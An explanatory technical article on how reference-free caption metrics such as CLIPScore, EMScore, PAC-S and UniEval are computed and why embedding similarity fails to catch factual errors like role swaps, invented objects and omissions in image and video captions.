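# Why reference-free similarity scores such as CLIPScore miss factual errors in image and video captions

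## What caption scores are for and what counts as a factual error

Image and video captioning systems describe pictures and clips in ordinary language. People use the captions to search image collections and to tell users with poor sight what a picture shows. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) trace captioning from programs that filled in templates to today's multimodal large language models, which take in images as well as text and write longer, more detailed captions.

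A caption metric turns such a description into a number. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed a metric that needs no human-written caption for comparison. A neural network called CLIP converts the image and the caption into lists of numbers, and the score reflects how close the two lists are. *EMScore* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to video. PAC-S, a later variant, first trains CLIP further on curated captions. All three metrics take little time and compute, but a caption's list can be close to the image's even when the caption is wrong about what happens in the image.

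### Why score captions automatically

People are the obvious judges of a caption, but they are slow. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) reports that the 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge, a public contest on everyday photographs, collected 255,000 human judgments. The judgments covered 17 sets of captions for 1,000 images, with three answers to each of five questions about every caption. Hessel and colleagues report that CLIPScore scores roughly 4,000 image–caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, the same 17,000 captions would take a little over four minutes, so a team can quickly compare its captioner with last week's version.

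That speed also makes it possible to score text that no person will ever read. Developers of image models collect pictures from the web with their accompanying text, much of which has nothing to do with the picture. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, started with some 50 billion pairs, computed the CLIP similarity of each, and removed about 90% of them by dropping English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. The cut-off is a judgment call. The earlier LAION-400M collection used 0.3, while DataComp, a testbed for data selection, keeps the top-scoring 30% of its pool. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), that 30% line falls at 0.281 with one CLIP model and at 0.243 with a larger one, so a pair scoring 0.25 on both would pass only with the larger model. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language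 Settings*, still describe filtering with a ready-made CLIP model as a popular method.

Scores can also be used to train a captioner, as in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022). The captioner writes two captions for an image, one by tracking several candidate sentences as it writes and the other by always choosing the most likely next word. If the first caption gets a higher CLIPScore than the second, training makes the first more likely; if it gets a lower one, training makes it less likely. The reward uses no human captions, so training doesn't discourage errors that leave the score unchanged, and it encourages errors that raise the score.

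A milder use of the score is to choose among several captions drafted by the captioner. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) lists this kind of quality-aware decoding, along with benchmarking and reward guidance, as uses that require a fast metric.

### With and without reference captions

Caption scoring conventionally relied on reference-based metrics, which compare the candidate caption with captions that people wrote for the same image (the references). Most of these metrics count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU measures what share of the candidate's n-grams also occur in the references, while ROUGE measures how much of the references appears in the candidate. METEOR allows for synonyms and word stems, and CIDEr gives distinctive phrases more weight than common ones. None of these metrics uses the image itself when scoring a caption.

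Word overlap can be high between captions of different pictures and low between captions of the same picture. Anderson and colleagues compare "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" with "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". These describe quite different pictures, but they share the five-word run "standing on top of a", which is enough for a high n-gram score. "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it" describe the same picture but have no words in common. Their metric, SPICE, instead parses captions into objects, attributes and relations and matches those. It still matches them against reference captions, so it is limited by what the references leave out.

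Shi and colleagues make this last point about video. In one clip, a man jumps into a lake. The references mention a cliff and a precipice, so a candidate caption that mentions a rock gets a lower score, even though "rock" is correct. In another clip, children play badminton in a gym. A caption that describes them playing "different games" gets a higher score because the word "games" occurs in a reference, even though the clip doesn't show different games. Most videos also have no references, since millions go online every day without anyone writing a careful description of them.

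A reference-free metric scores a candidate caption using only the caption and the image or video. Hessel and colleagues argue for this approach on the grounds that people can judge whether a caption fits a picture by looking at the two together, without five other captions for comparison. Gomes and colleagues add that most real applications have no human-written captions to consult.

Scoring without references gives up a person's statement of what the picture shows, in the same medium as the candidate caption. Shi and colleagues concede that matching text with text is easier than matching text with video, and both their metric and CLIPScore have a second version that uses references where they exist. "Reference-free" also describes only the scoring step. The underlying model learned what goes with what from hundreds of millions of texts that accompanied pictures on the web, so the metric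 still depends on other people's descriptions, through its training set rather than the test set.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, by which a model represents an image, a video frame, a word or a sentence. In the version of CLIP that CLIPScore uses, every image becomes 512 numbers and so does every caption. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

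$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. When both vectors have length 1, the cosine equals the numerator.

OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), is a dual encoder. An image encoder turns the whole image (or video) into one vector, and a text encoder turns the whole caption into another. The two networks exchange no information before the cosine between these vectors is computed. This cosine is called the global similarity, and CLIPScore is a rescaled version of it.

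OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from public web sources. Each pair's text had to contain one of 500,000 queries, a list that began with every word occurring at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. To keep the coverage broad, OpenAI took up to 20,000 pairs per query. It has never released the dataset. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, most outside replications instead use LAION's data, which was filtered with CLIP.

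Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every text. Training raises the N cosines that belong to real pairs and lowers the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives just over a billion combinations per step. They had first tried training a model to produce the exact words of each text, but this was slow, so they switched to predicting which text "as a whole" belongs with which image, which they call a potentially easier task.

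### The kinds of error

*Models See Hallucinations* (Liu and Wan, 2023) defines a factual error in a video caption as a span of text that contradicts the video or describes something that does not appear in it. This definition is an adequate starting point, but it covers very different kinds of mistakes, and a metric may detect one kind well and another badly.

One example is a clip whose true caption is "A woman hands a boy an umbrella". The verb has three arguments, the linguist's term for the participants in an event: the giver, the recipient and the thing given. Here, the place where an event happens and the instrument used also count as arguments. An error of order needs a second event, so in the next few seconds of the clip the boy opens the umbrella.

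We can see what each error does by treating a caption as Anderson and colleagues do, as a set of small claims that are each true or false of the image. The caption about the umbrella makes five claims: there is a woman, there is a boy, there is an umbrella, the woman hands the umbrella over, and the boy receives it.

| Error | Caption | Claims that hold | True of the clip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A woman hands a boy an umbrella. | 5 of 5 | Yes |
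| Wrong object | A woman hands a boy a guitar. | 2 of 5 | No |
| Invented object | A woman hands a boy an umbrella, and a dog sits beside them. | 5 of 7 | No |
| Role swap | A boy hands a woman an umbrella. | 3 of 5 | No |
| Omission | A woman hands over an umbrella. | 3 of 3 | Yes, but incomplete |
| Wrong order | A boy opens an umbrella, and then a woman hands it to him. | 6 of 7 | No |

The counts depend on how finely one divides the sentence, and they do not measure how serious the errors are. A caption that says the boy gave the umbrella away gets the event backwards, whatever fraction of the caption is wrong.

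A wrong object replaces something in the clip, while an invented object corresponds to nothing there. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) uses "object hallucination" for any object a caption names that is not in the scene, which covers both the guitar and the dog. The distinction is still useful because the guitar caption has also lost the umbrella, while the dog caption has lost nothing. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) treats the two errors differently in its rules for human raters. If a caption calls an otter a dog, the rater marks the mistake once and then reads "dog" as "otter" when judging how much the caption covers. The rater can't make such a substitution for a table that is nowhere in the picture, because there is nothing to match it with.

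A role swap keeps every participant in a caption but exchanges their roles. This requires a verb with at least two participants, which many image captions lack. Anderson and colleagues give the example "a very tall building with a train sitting next to it". Liu and Wan sort errors mainly into those about persons, actions, objects and adjectives, with no separate category for role swaps. Gomes and colleagues do have one, "actant swap", alongside categories for other caption errors such as wrong counts, wrong spatial relations and misread text in the image.

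Omission differs from the other errors because dropping a claim from a true caption cannot make it false. It reduces coverage instead. Kasai and colleagues score each caption from 1 to 5 on the accuracy of what it states (precision) and, separately, on how much of the salient information it includes (recall). Their limiting case is the caption "there is something on something", which gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against treating a test of whether a caption mentions a given object as a test for hallucination. A "no" only means that the caption leaves the object out, and wordy models would look more truthful simply for mentioning more.

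Not everything a caption leaves out should count as an omission. Captions are summaries, as Rohrbach and colleagues point out, and nobody expects them to list everything in view. A caption can leave out the pavement, but leaving out the boy should count because he is one of the three participants who define the event.

There is no general rule for how heavily to penalize omissions relative to falsehoods. Rohrbach and colleagues cite evidence that human judges put correctness above specificity, but also a study in which visually impaired users were divided over whether they wanted coverage or correctness. Kasai and colleagues average their two scores, so a caption with a wrong detail and full coverage (3 and 5) beats the empty one above (5 and 1), and they accept that coverage might reasonably come first in captions for social media. Any single score has to fix the relative weight of correctness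 and coverage. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) objects to using such a score as a training reward, because a rise could mean either that captions have become better grounded in the image or merely that they have become safer and less detailed.

A caption can also make a claim that the clip neither confirms nor rules out, such as "son" in "A woman hands her son an umbrella". Raters following Kasai and colleagues would take off one precision point for this. The test set in *ClaimDiff-RL* counts a claim as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it, so "son" would not count. Liu and Wan's wording could support either judgment. This ambiguity doesn't affect the errors in the table, because each can be confirmed from the clip.

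### About the scene, or true of it

Every caption in the table is about the same clip. Any of them, except perhaps the one with the guitar, would help someone search a video library for the moment with the umbrella. A caption can be more or less relevant to a scene, and naming the right people and things makes it much more relevant. But one false claim is enough to make the whole caption false. A true caption can also be barely relevant. For example, "somebody moves something" is true of this clip and of nearly every other clip.

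The text that accompanies a picture on the web mostly indicates what the picture is about. Nicolicioiu and colleagues say the image and text in a good training pair should express "the same story, idea, or scene", which the role-swapped caption arguably does. LAION's texts are alt-text, which web pages supply for screen readers to read aloud or for display when an image cannot load. Schuhmann and colleagues searched their collection for "A dog rolling in the snow at sunset", and one of the pictures they retrieved has the text "sun snow dog". This is a good label, but it has no verb and so describes no event that could be wrong.

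Human ratings can also combine relevance and accuracy in a single score. In Flickr8K-Expert, one of the sets of human judgments Hessel and colleagues used to test CLIPScore, experts graded captions from 1, for a caption unrelated to the image, to 4, for one that describes the image without any errors.

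## How CLIPScore, EMScore, PAC-S and UniEval are computed

CLIPScore, EMScore and PAC-S all start from cosine similarities between CLIP embeddings, but they differ in which similarities they use and whether CLIP has been trained further. UniEval, which is sometimes listed with them, is a text model that answers yes-or-no questions and takes no image as input. *DualFact+* (Oguz, Hamidullah and colleagues, 2026) states that all four "measure global semantic similarity in joint embedding spaces". This is accurate for CLIPScore, and for PAC-S when it scores images, but wrong for UniEval. It is only partly accurate for EMScore, which also compares single words with single frames.

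### CLIPScore

Hessel and colleagues compare CLIP's vector for the image, v, with its vector for the caption, c. The image encoder works on a 224-by-224-pixel image, divided into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. Before encoding the caption, Hessel and colleagues put the words "A photo depicts" in front of it, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings. OpenAI's own suggestion, "A photo of", also worked well. The score is

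$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

This procedure uses CLIP's weights as OpenAI released them, with no further training. A captioning system's score is the mean of its captions' scores.

The "max" turns a negative cosine into zero. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, but they keep the "max" because the reference-based version of the metric uses a harmonic mean, which is undefined for negative numbers.

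The factor of 2.5 makes the scores easier to read by stretching the raw cosines, which ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4 in their data, to a range of roughly 0 to 1. If a true caption of the umbrella scene has a cosine of 0.31 with the image and the role-swapped caption has 0.30, their scores are 0.775 and 0.75. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.025 but carries no more information, because multiplying every cosine by the same positive number can't change which caption ranks higher. A score of 0.775 also doesn't mean that 77.5% of the caption is correct. Scores can exceed 1, since a cosine of 0.42 would give 1.05.

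Hessel and colleagues warn that the constant 2.5 suits only the CLIP model they used, ViT-B/32, since cosines from larger models may be distributed differently. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) nevertheless keeps the 2.5 in its formula for "a given CLIP model". The same computation also works with other dual encoders. *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics* (2024) describes BLIPScore, which uses a model called BLIP in place of CLIP. A CLIPScore in a results table is therefore hard to interpret unless the table also names the model used.

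RefCLIPScore, the reference-based version, also takes the cosine between the candidate caption and each human-written caption and keeps the highest, or zero if the highest is negative. RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of this number and CLIPScore. The factor of 2.5 in CLIPScore matters here because it raises the image cosines to about the scale of the text cosines, so both count roughly equally.

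### EMScore

CLIP takes one image at a time, so a video metric needs a rule for combining frames. EMScore, by Shi and colleagues, uses two rules and averages the results. Like CLIPScore, it uses the ViT-B/32 model without further training.

The coarse rule produces a global similarity. The image encoder gives a vector for each frame, and Shi and colleagues scale every one of these vectors to length 1, average them, and scale the average back to length 1. The result, f_V, stands for the whole video, although averaging discards the order of the frames. Its inner product with the caption's vector f_X is the coarse score:

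$$\mathbf f_V=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf f_{v_i}}{\bigl\lVert\sum_i \mathbf f_{v_i}\bigr\rVert},\qquad \text{EMScore}_c=\mathbf f_X\cdot\mathbf f_V$$

The fine rule goes below the level of the whole caption. CLIP's software splits a caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a start token and an end-of-sentence token. The text encoder then produces a vector for every token. CLIPScore uses only the vector at the end-of-sentence token, which serves as the embedding of the whole caption. EMScore keeps all of them and compares each token x with each frame v:

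$$P=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{v\in V}\,\mathbf f_x\cdot\mathbf f_v,\qquad R=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\max_{x\in X}\,\mathbf f_x\cdot\mathbf f_v,\qquad \text{EMScore}_f=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here |X| is the number of tokens and |V| is the number of frames. Precision (P) is the average similarity between each token and its closest frame. Recall (R) is the average similarity between each frame and its closest token. The last expression, F1, is the harmonic mean of P and R.

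Shi and colleagues use precision to measure whether the caption is free of incorrect details and recall to measure whether it leaves anything out. The formulas are weaker than these descriptions because they match each item to its closest counterpart, however poor the match. A word for something that never appears in the video still has a closest frame and adds a cosine to the sum. The formula doesn't guarantee that this cosine is lower than a correct word's would be. Likewise, every frame has a closest token, even if the caption describes little of the frame.

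It is also unclear how informative the cosine of a single word is, because CLIP's training compared images with the end-of-sentence vector, and the closeness of the other tokens to an image is a by-product. Hessel and colleagues tried versions of CLIPScore that match regions or tokens and found them no better for images. Shi and colleagues argue that video is different because the things in view change over time, and a single averaged vector can lose them. Their fine rule does at least let a user look up which frame each word matched.

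Words such as "the" and "and" have no visual counterpart, so EMScore gives them less weight in the precision. The weight of a token is its inverse document frequency (idf), computed over a collection of N captions:

$$\text{idf}(x)=-\log\frac{\text{number of captions that contain }x}{N}$$

In a collection of 1,000 captions, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of 0. One that occurs in 200 gets about 1.6 (with natural logarithms), and one that occurs in 10 gets about 4.6. If "woman" is the second of these and "umbrella" the third, a mismatch on the umbrella costs nearly three times as much as the same mismatch on the woman. The weighted precision is

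$$P=\frac{\sum_{x}\text{idf}(x)\,\max_{v}\mathbf f_x\cdot\mathbf f_v}{\sum_{x}\text{idf}(x)}$$

The end-of-sentence token occurs in every caption, so the formula would give it a weight of 0. Because this token summarizes the sentence, Shi and colleagues kept it by manually setting its weight to the average of all the idf values. Recall weights every frame equally. The word "the" therefore has almost no influence on precision, but in recall it can still be the closest token to a frame. Changing the collection used to compute the weights can also change a caption's score, even if the caption and the video stay the same.

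The final score is the plain average of the two rules:

$$\text{EMScore}=\frac{\text{EMScore}_c+\text{EMScore}_f}{2}$$

To show how the parts combine, this invented example uses two frames with a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a caption reduced to "woman", "boy" and the end-of-sentence token. It omits the idf weights and the start token.

| Token | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Highest for the token |
|---|---|---|---|
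| "woman" | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| "boy" | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| end of sentence | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| **Highest for the frame** | 0.30 | 0.29 | |

Precision is the mean of the last column, (0.28 + 0.26 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.28. Recall is the mean of the bottom row, (0.30 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.295. Both values in that row come from the end-of-sentence token, which matters when a caption leaves someone out. F1 is 2 × 0.28 × 0.295 / 0.575 ≈ 0.287.

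The coarse score uses the average of the two frame vectors, which has length √((1 + 0.8) / 2) ≈ 0.949. Dividing the caption's mean cosine with the frames, 0.295, by this length gives a coarse score of 0.311. EMScore is then (0.311 + 0.287) / 2 ≈ 0.299.

The coarse score of 0.311 is higher than the caption's cosine with either frame because averaging two different vectors gives a shorter one, and scaling that back to length 1 raises its inner products. Two identical frames would give 0.295, while two frames with a cosine of 0.5 between them would give 0.341. So a clip with more visual variety gets a higher coarse score from the same frame-by-frame cosines. This doesn't change how the coarse score ranks two captions of the same clip, since both are divided by the same vector length, but it makes comparisons between clips less reliable.

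The invented numbers are close to real ones. Oguz and colleagues computed EMScore for captions that Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, wrote for instructional videos. The average was 0.279 for furniture-making videos and 0.280 for cooking videos. Scores such as the 0.710 that Shi and colleagues print beside a correct caption of the badminton clip are much higher only because they rescaled the scores in that illustration to run from 0 to 1. EMScore has no scaling constant like CLIPScore's 2.5.

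This absence shows in the reference-based version, EMScore_ref. It repeats the calculation with a human-written caption in place of the video, takes the highest score across the references, and averages it with the video score. On the furniture videos, Oguz and colleagues report 0.743 for the text score and 0.279 for the video score, which average to 0.511. Nearly three quarters of the total therefore comes from comparing text with text. These figures don't show which score affects the ranking of captions more, because that depends on how much each score varies. But unlike RefCLIPScore, EMScore_ref isn't designed to balance the two.

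### PAC-S and PAC-S++

Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, keep CLIPScore's formula and change the model underneath it. Their complaint is about CLIP's training data. Alt-text from the web is a poor example of what a caption should be, and web pictures differ from the photographs on which people test captioners. They therefore train CLIP a little further on better captions and then compute

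$$\text{PAC-S}(t,v)=2\times\max(\cos(t,v),\,0)$$

where t is the caption's vector. The constant is 2 instead of 2.5, again to stretch the scores towards the range from 0 to 1. Cosines of 0.31 and 0.30 would now become 0.62 and 0.60. A PAC-S of 0.62 is therefore not a worse result than a CLIPScore of 0.775, and the two scales have no fixed exchange rate, because the further training also moves the cosines.

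The better captions come from COCO, a collection of more than 120,000 everyday photographs, each with five captions written by people. Sarto and colleagues set aside 5,000 photographs for validation and 5,000 for testing, and train on the rest. They also use BLIP to generate an extra caption for each photograph, and the image generator Stable Diffusion to generate a picture for each human caption. Each training example therefore has four parts: a photograph v, a human caption t, a generated picture v′ and a generated caption t′.

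Training uses the same kind of loss as CLIP's own. For a batch of N photographs and their human captions it is

$$L_{V,T}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the matching caption's share of the sum over all captions in the batch for photograph i. The second is the matching photograph's share of the sum over all photographs for caption i. The loss falls as these shares rise. The temperature τ determines how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect the shares. At τ = 0.01, close to its value at the end of OpenAI's CLIP training, a pair whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's has a term about 2.7 times as large in the sum. A matching pair therefore needs only a modestly higher cosine than the others, which helps explain why CLIP's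 cosines can stay below 0.4 even for good captions.

The full loss adds two more terms of the same form, one for generated pictures with human captions and one for photographs with generated captions:

$$L=L_{V,T}+\lambda_v L_{V',T}+\lambda_t L_{V,T'}$$

Sarto and colleagues tried various weights and kept those that gave the best average across their datasets, λ_v = 0.05 and λ_t = 0.1. The generated material therefore counts much less than the human captions, which have a weight of 1.

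In this training, Sarto and colleagues leave both encoders unchanged and adjust only CLIP's final projections, the two matrices that map the encoders' outputs into the shared space where the cosine is computed. This limits what the training can fix, because a new projection can enlarge a difference between two captions that is already in the text encoder's output, but can't create one. If the encoder gives nearly the same output for "A woman hands a boy an umbrella" and "A boy hands a woman an umbrella", there is very little difference for the projection to enlarge.

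PAC-S++, introduced in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024), uses the same score formula but applies low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to every layer of both encoders. LoRA freezes a weight matrix and adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices. Here the correction has rank 4, so adapting a 512 by 512 matrix means training 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. The correction can change how the encoder combines the words of a caption, which a new final projection cannot do.

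The weights of the generated material also changed, to 0.1 for images and 0.001 for captions. The generated captions have a thousandth of the weight of the human captions, so they are unlikely to have much influence on PAC-S++. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (2025) still describes both metrics as CLIPScore variants whose CLIP has been fine-tuned on generated images and captions. That is accurate, but it can make the generated captions seem more influential than they are.

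"Positive-augmented" in both titles means that the added examples are matching pairs, not false captions. The model still learns to separate each photograph from the captions of the 255 other photographs in its batch of 256. Most of those captions describe a different scene. Training would contrast "A woman hands a boy an umbrella" with captions about kitchens, buses and giraffes, and only by rare coincidence with a caption that gets one thing about the same scene wrong. The loss also treats the extra pairs as matches whether or not their captions are accurate. If BLIP adds a dog to its caption of a photograph that has none, training still pulls the caption and the photograph together.

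*Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics* describes UMIC, a reference-free metric from 2021 that fine-tunes the vision-and-language model UNITER to tell true captions from synthetic false ones. Hessel and colleagues called this approach complementary to theirs and suggested testing whether the two could be combined. PAC-S instead improved the examples of good captions.

For video, both versions of PAC-S follow the same steps as EMScore but use the retrained encoders. They average the frame vectors for the coarse score, match tokens with frames for the fine score, apply idf weights to the precision, and average the two results. The video formula doesn't include the scaling constant. Because the steps are the same, PAC-S shares any property that follows from EMScore's arithmetic. For example, changing the order of the frames doesn't change the score.

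Sarto and colleagues also use PAC-S++ instead of CLIPScore as the reward when training a captioner, comparing each draft's score with the average for five drafts. Earlier training with CLIPScore had produced long, repetitive captions, and they hoped a scoring model trained on cleaner text would avoid this.

### UniEval

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, built UniEval to judge summaries and chatbot replies. It is a fine-tuned version of T5, a language model from Google that takes text in and gives text out. Its input consists of a question q, the candidate text x, a context c such as the document behind a summary, and for some questions a reference text y. The score depends on how probable the model makes the words "Yes" and "No" as its answer:

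$$s=\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c,q)}{P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c,q)+P(\text{No}\mid x,y,c,q)}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. The network processes the candidate and the context together, without comparing embeddings.

What UniEval measures depends on the question given to the model. For coherence, the question is "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" For factual agreement, which Zhong and colleagues call consistency, it is "Is this claim consistent with the document?" Only the relevance score compares a summary with a reference text. For consistency, UniEval scores each sentence separately and takes the average, so a long text can score well despite a false sentence. For example, three sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.725. A one-sentence caption doesn't have this problem.

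Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval in two stages. The first used 185,523 yes-or-no examples from existing datasets, almost half of them for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The second used 30,000 synthetic examples for each quality, half of them good and half bad. For summaries, the good examples were human-written summaries of news articles. To make inconsistent ones, they altered good summaries by substituting antonyms, editing numbers, replacing entities (such as names) or removing part of a sentence. For other qualities they made different changes, such as repeating, deleting or shuffling a run of words to make a summary less fluent.

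UniEval has therefore been trained on statements that differ from a true one in a single detail, whereas PAC-S has not. A number edit turns one boy into two, and an entity replacement produces a wrong object or person, but none of the four edits is designed to swap the roles of two participants. Pruning may also teach the model to treat an omission as a contradiction, because "A woman hands over an umbrella", a pruned version of the true caption, is itself true. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this sort of noise in their synthetic data, though their example concerns fluency.

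UniEval does well on text, which it was designed to evaluate. In SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries, its consistency scores had a rank correlation of 0.446 with the human ones (1 would be the same order throughout). BERTScore, which compares a summary with a reference by embedding similarity, reached 0.110. A version of UniEval trained for consistency alone reached 0.472, but only 0.417 without the inference examples, so training on inference seems to be part of the reason UniEval does well. On a second benchmark, the linear correlation was 0.682 for summaries that mostly copy phrases from the article but 0.461 for summaries that reword it. Both benchmarks use English news text. Zhong and colleagues tried only one size of T5, and they add that nobody can tell how the model arrives at a given score.

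None of these results concerns images. To check whether a caption is true with UniEval, someone has to replace the source document with a text describing the image or video, and the score then measures the caption's agreement with that text. If a person wrote the text, UniEval becomes a reference-based metric and is limited by whatever that person left out. If another model wrote it, that model's mistakes affect the score. For example, if the description wrongly states that the boy hands over the umbrella, the role-swapped caption would agree with it and the true caption would not. Captions also differ from news summaries in style and length, and UniEval's training included no captions.

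The one clear use of UniEval on text about pictures avoids this difficulty by rating only the quality of the writing. Gado, Taliee and colleagues (2025), in *VIST-GPT*, trained a model to write a five-sentence story for a sequence of five photographs, and used UniEval to rate how coherent, understandable and fluent the stories were. They measured agreement with the photographs using other metrics, including GROOViST, which uses CLIP embeddings to match the nouns of a story with its images. Oguz and colleagues list UniEval among the embedding metrics, but their experiments compare captions using BLEU, ROUGE, SPICE, BERTScore and EMScore.

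Some of the confusion may arise because two unrelated projects are named UniEval. *UniEval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for models that both generate images and answer questions about them. Such a model receives 1,234 prompts, generates four images for each, and then answers multiple-choice questions about its own images. Its UniScore is the share of correct answers, averaged over 13 categories. This benchmark grades models that generate images from text, so it is not a metric for captions of existing images.

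## Why closeness of embeddings is not correctness

CLIPScore reduces an image and a caption to a single cosine, and a false caption can get almost the same cosine as a true one. The usual explanation has four steps:

1. The caption reaches the score only through its vector.
2. Contrastive training mostly compares an image with captions of unrelated images, so knowing which things a caption names is usually enough to pick the right one.
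3. Captions that share their content words therefore end up close together.
4. The image's vector has little reliable component along the direction in which two such captions differ.

The claim about the caption's vector follows from the formula. The others depend on how models turn out after training, so they need support from measurements. Some of the best-known evidence for them is weaker than it looks.

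### The gap between two scores

If two captions have the same vector, CLIPScore gives them the same score for every image, even if their meanings differ. The image encoder also runs without access to the caption, so if the image vector doesn't capture who is holding the umbrella, a caption that mentions the umbrella can't add that information. EMScore isn't limited to one vector per caption, because it compares every token's vector with every frame's vector. A token's vector depends on the words around it, so "boy" can have different vectors in a caption and its role-swapped version, but the frame vectors are still computed without the caption.

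Let v be the image's vector, c₁ the true caption's and c₂ the false one's, all of length 1. The gap between the two cosines is

$$v\cdot c_1-v\cdot c_2=v\cdot(c_1-c_2)=\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert\cos\theta,\qquad \lVert c_1-c_2\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\,c_1\cdot c_2}$$

where θ is the angle between v and the difference c₁ − c₂. Since cos θ is at most 1, the gap is at most √(2 − 2 c₁·c₂).

Suppose the embeddings of "A woman hands a boy an umbrella" and "A boy hands a woman an umbrella" have a cosine of 0.98 with each other. The difference between the embeddings then has length √0.04 = 0.2, so an image's cosines with the two captions can differ by at most 0.2. They differ by that much only if the image vector v points exactly along the difference. If v has a cosine of 0.05 with the difference, the gap is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 0.025 in CLIPScore. The 0.01 matches the gap between the cosines of 0.31 and 0.30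 used earlier for these two captions.

| Cosine between the captions | Length of their difference | Cosine of v with the difference | Gap | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | True caption |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.01 | False caption |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | True caption |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | False caption |

Moving the caption embeddings apart makes the gap between their scores five times as large but doesn't change which caption scores higher. Closeness therefore explains small margins but not wrong rankings, which only misalignment causes. Small margins still matter to anyone who compares scores across images or applies a fixed cut-off. For example, LAION's filter, which has a cut-off of 0.28, would keep both umbrella captions.

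A cosine of 0.05 is also weak evidence, because two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√512 ≈ ±0.044. With a cosine that small, CLIP could easily rank one pair of captions correctly by luck. Only a test with many pairs can show whether the sign is right more than half the time.

Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, express the same geometry by splitting the two caption embeddings into their mean m = (c₁ + c₂)/2 and their half-difference Δ = (c₁ − c₂)/2, which are always at right angles when the embeddings have equal length. The true caption's cosine is v·m + v·Δ and the false one's is v·m − v·Δ. In the umbrella example, v·m is 0.305 and v·Δ is 0.005, so almost the whole score comes from what the two captions have in common. That common part cancels when we rank the two captions for the same image.

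### What contrastive training requires

During training, CLIP has to match each picture with its own caption among 32,768. Hardly any of the other captions will mention a woman, a boy and an umbrella together, so a model that detects those three things will nearly always find the match, even if it doesn't encode who handed the umbrella to whom.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how far trained models can get without word order. They took two standard retrieval sets, COCO with 5,000 test images and Flickr30k with 1,000, and shuffled the words of every caption. The model then had to find a caption belonging to each image. These are CLIP's results, as the share of images for which its top choice was right:

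| Captions | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3% | 78.4% |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0% | 69.0% |
| All words shuffled | 34.1% | 58.7% |

They also cut the COCO images into nine patches and rearranged those, which left CLIP with 28.4%.

When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled every word in the COCO captions, CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers. They call such losses marginal, which seems too strong here. Still, CLIP found a right caption for a third of the images among some 25,000 shuffled captions. Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives is closer to a role swap, because it leaves the other words in place and exchanges the things they connect. CLIP kept five sixths of its correct answers in that test.

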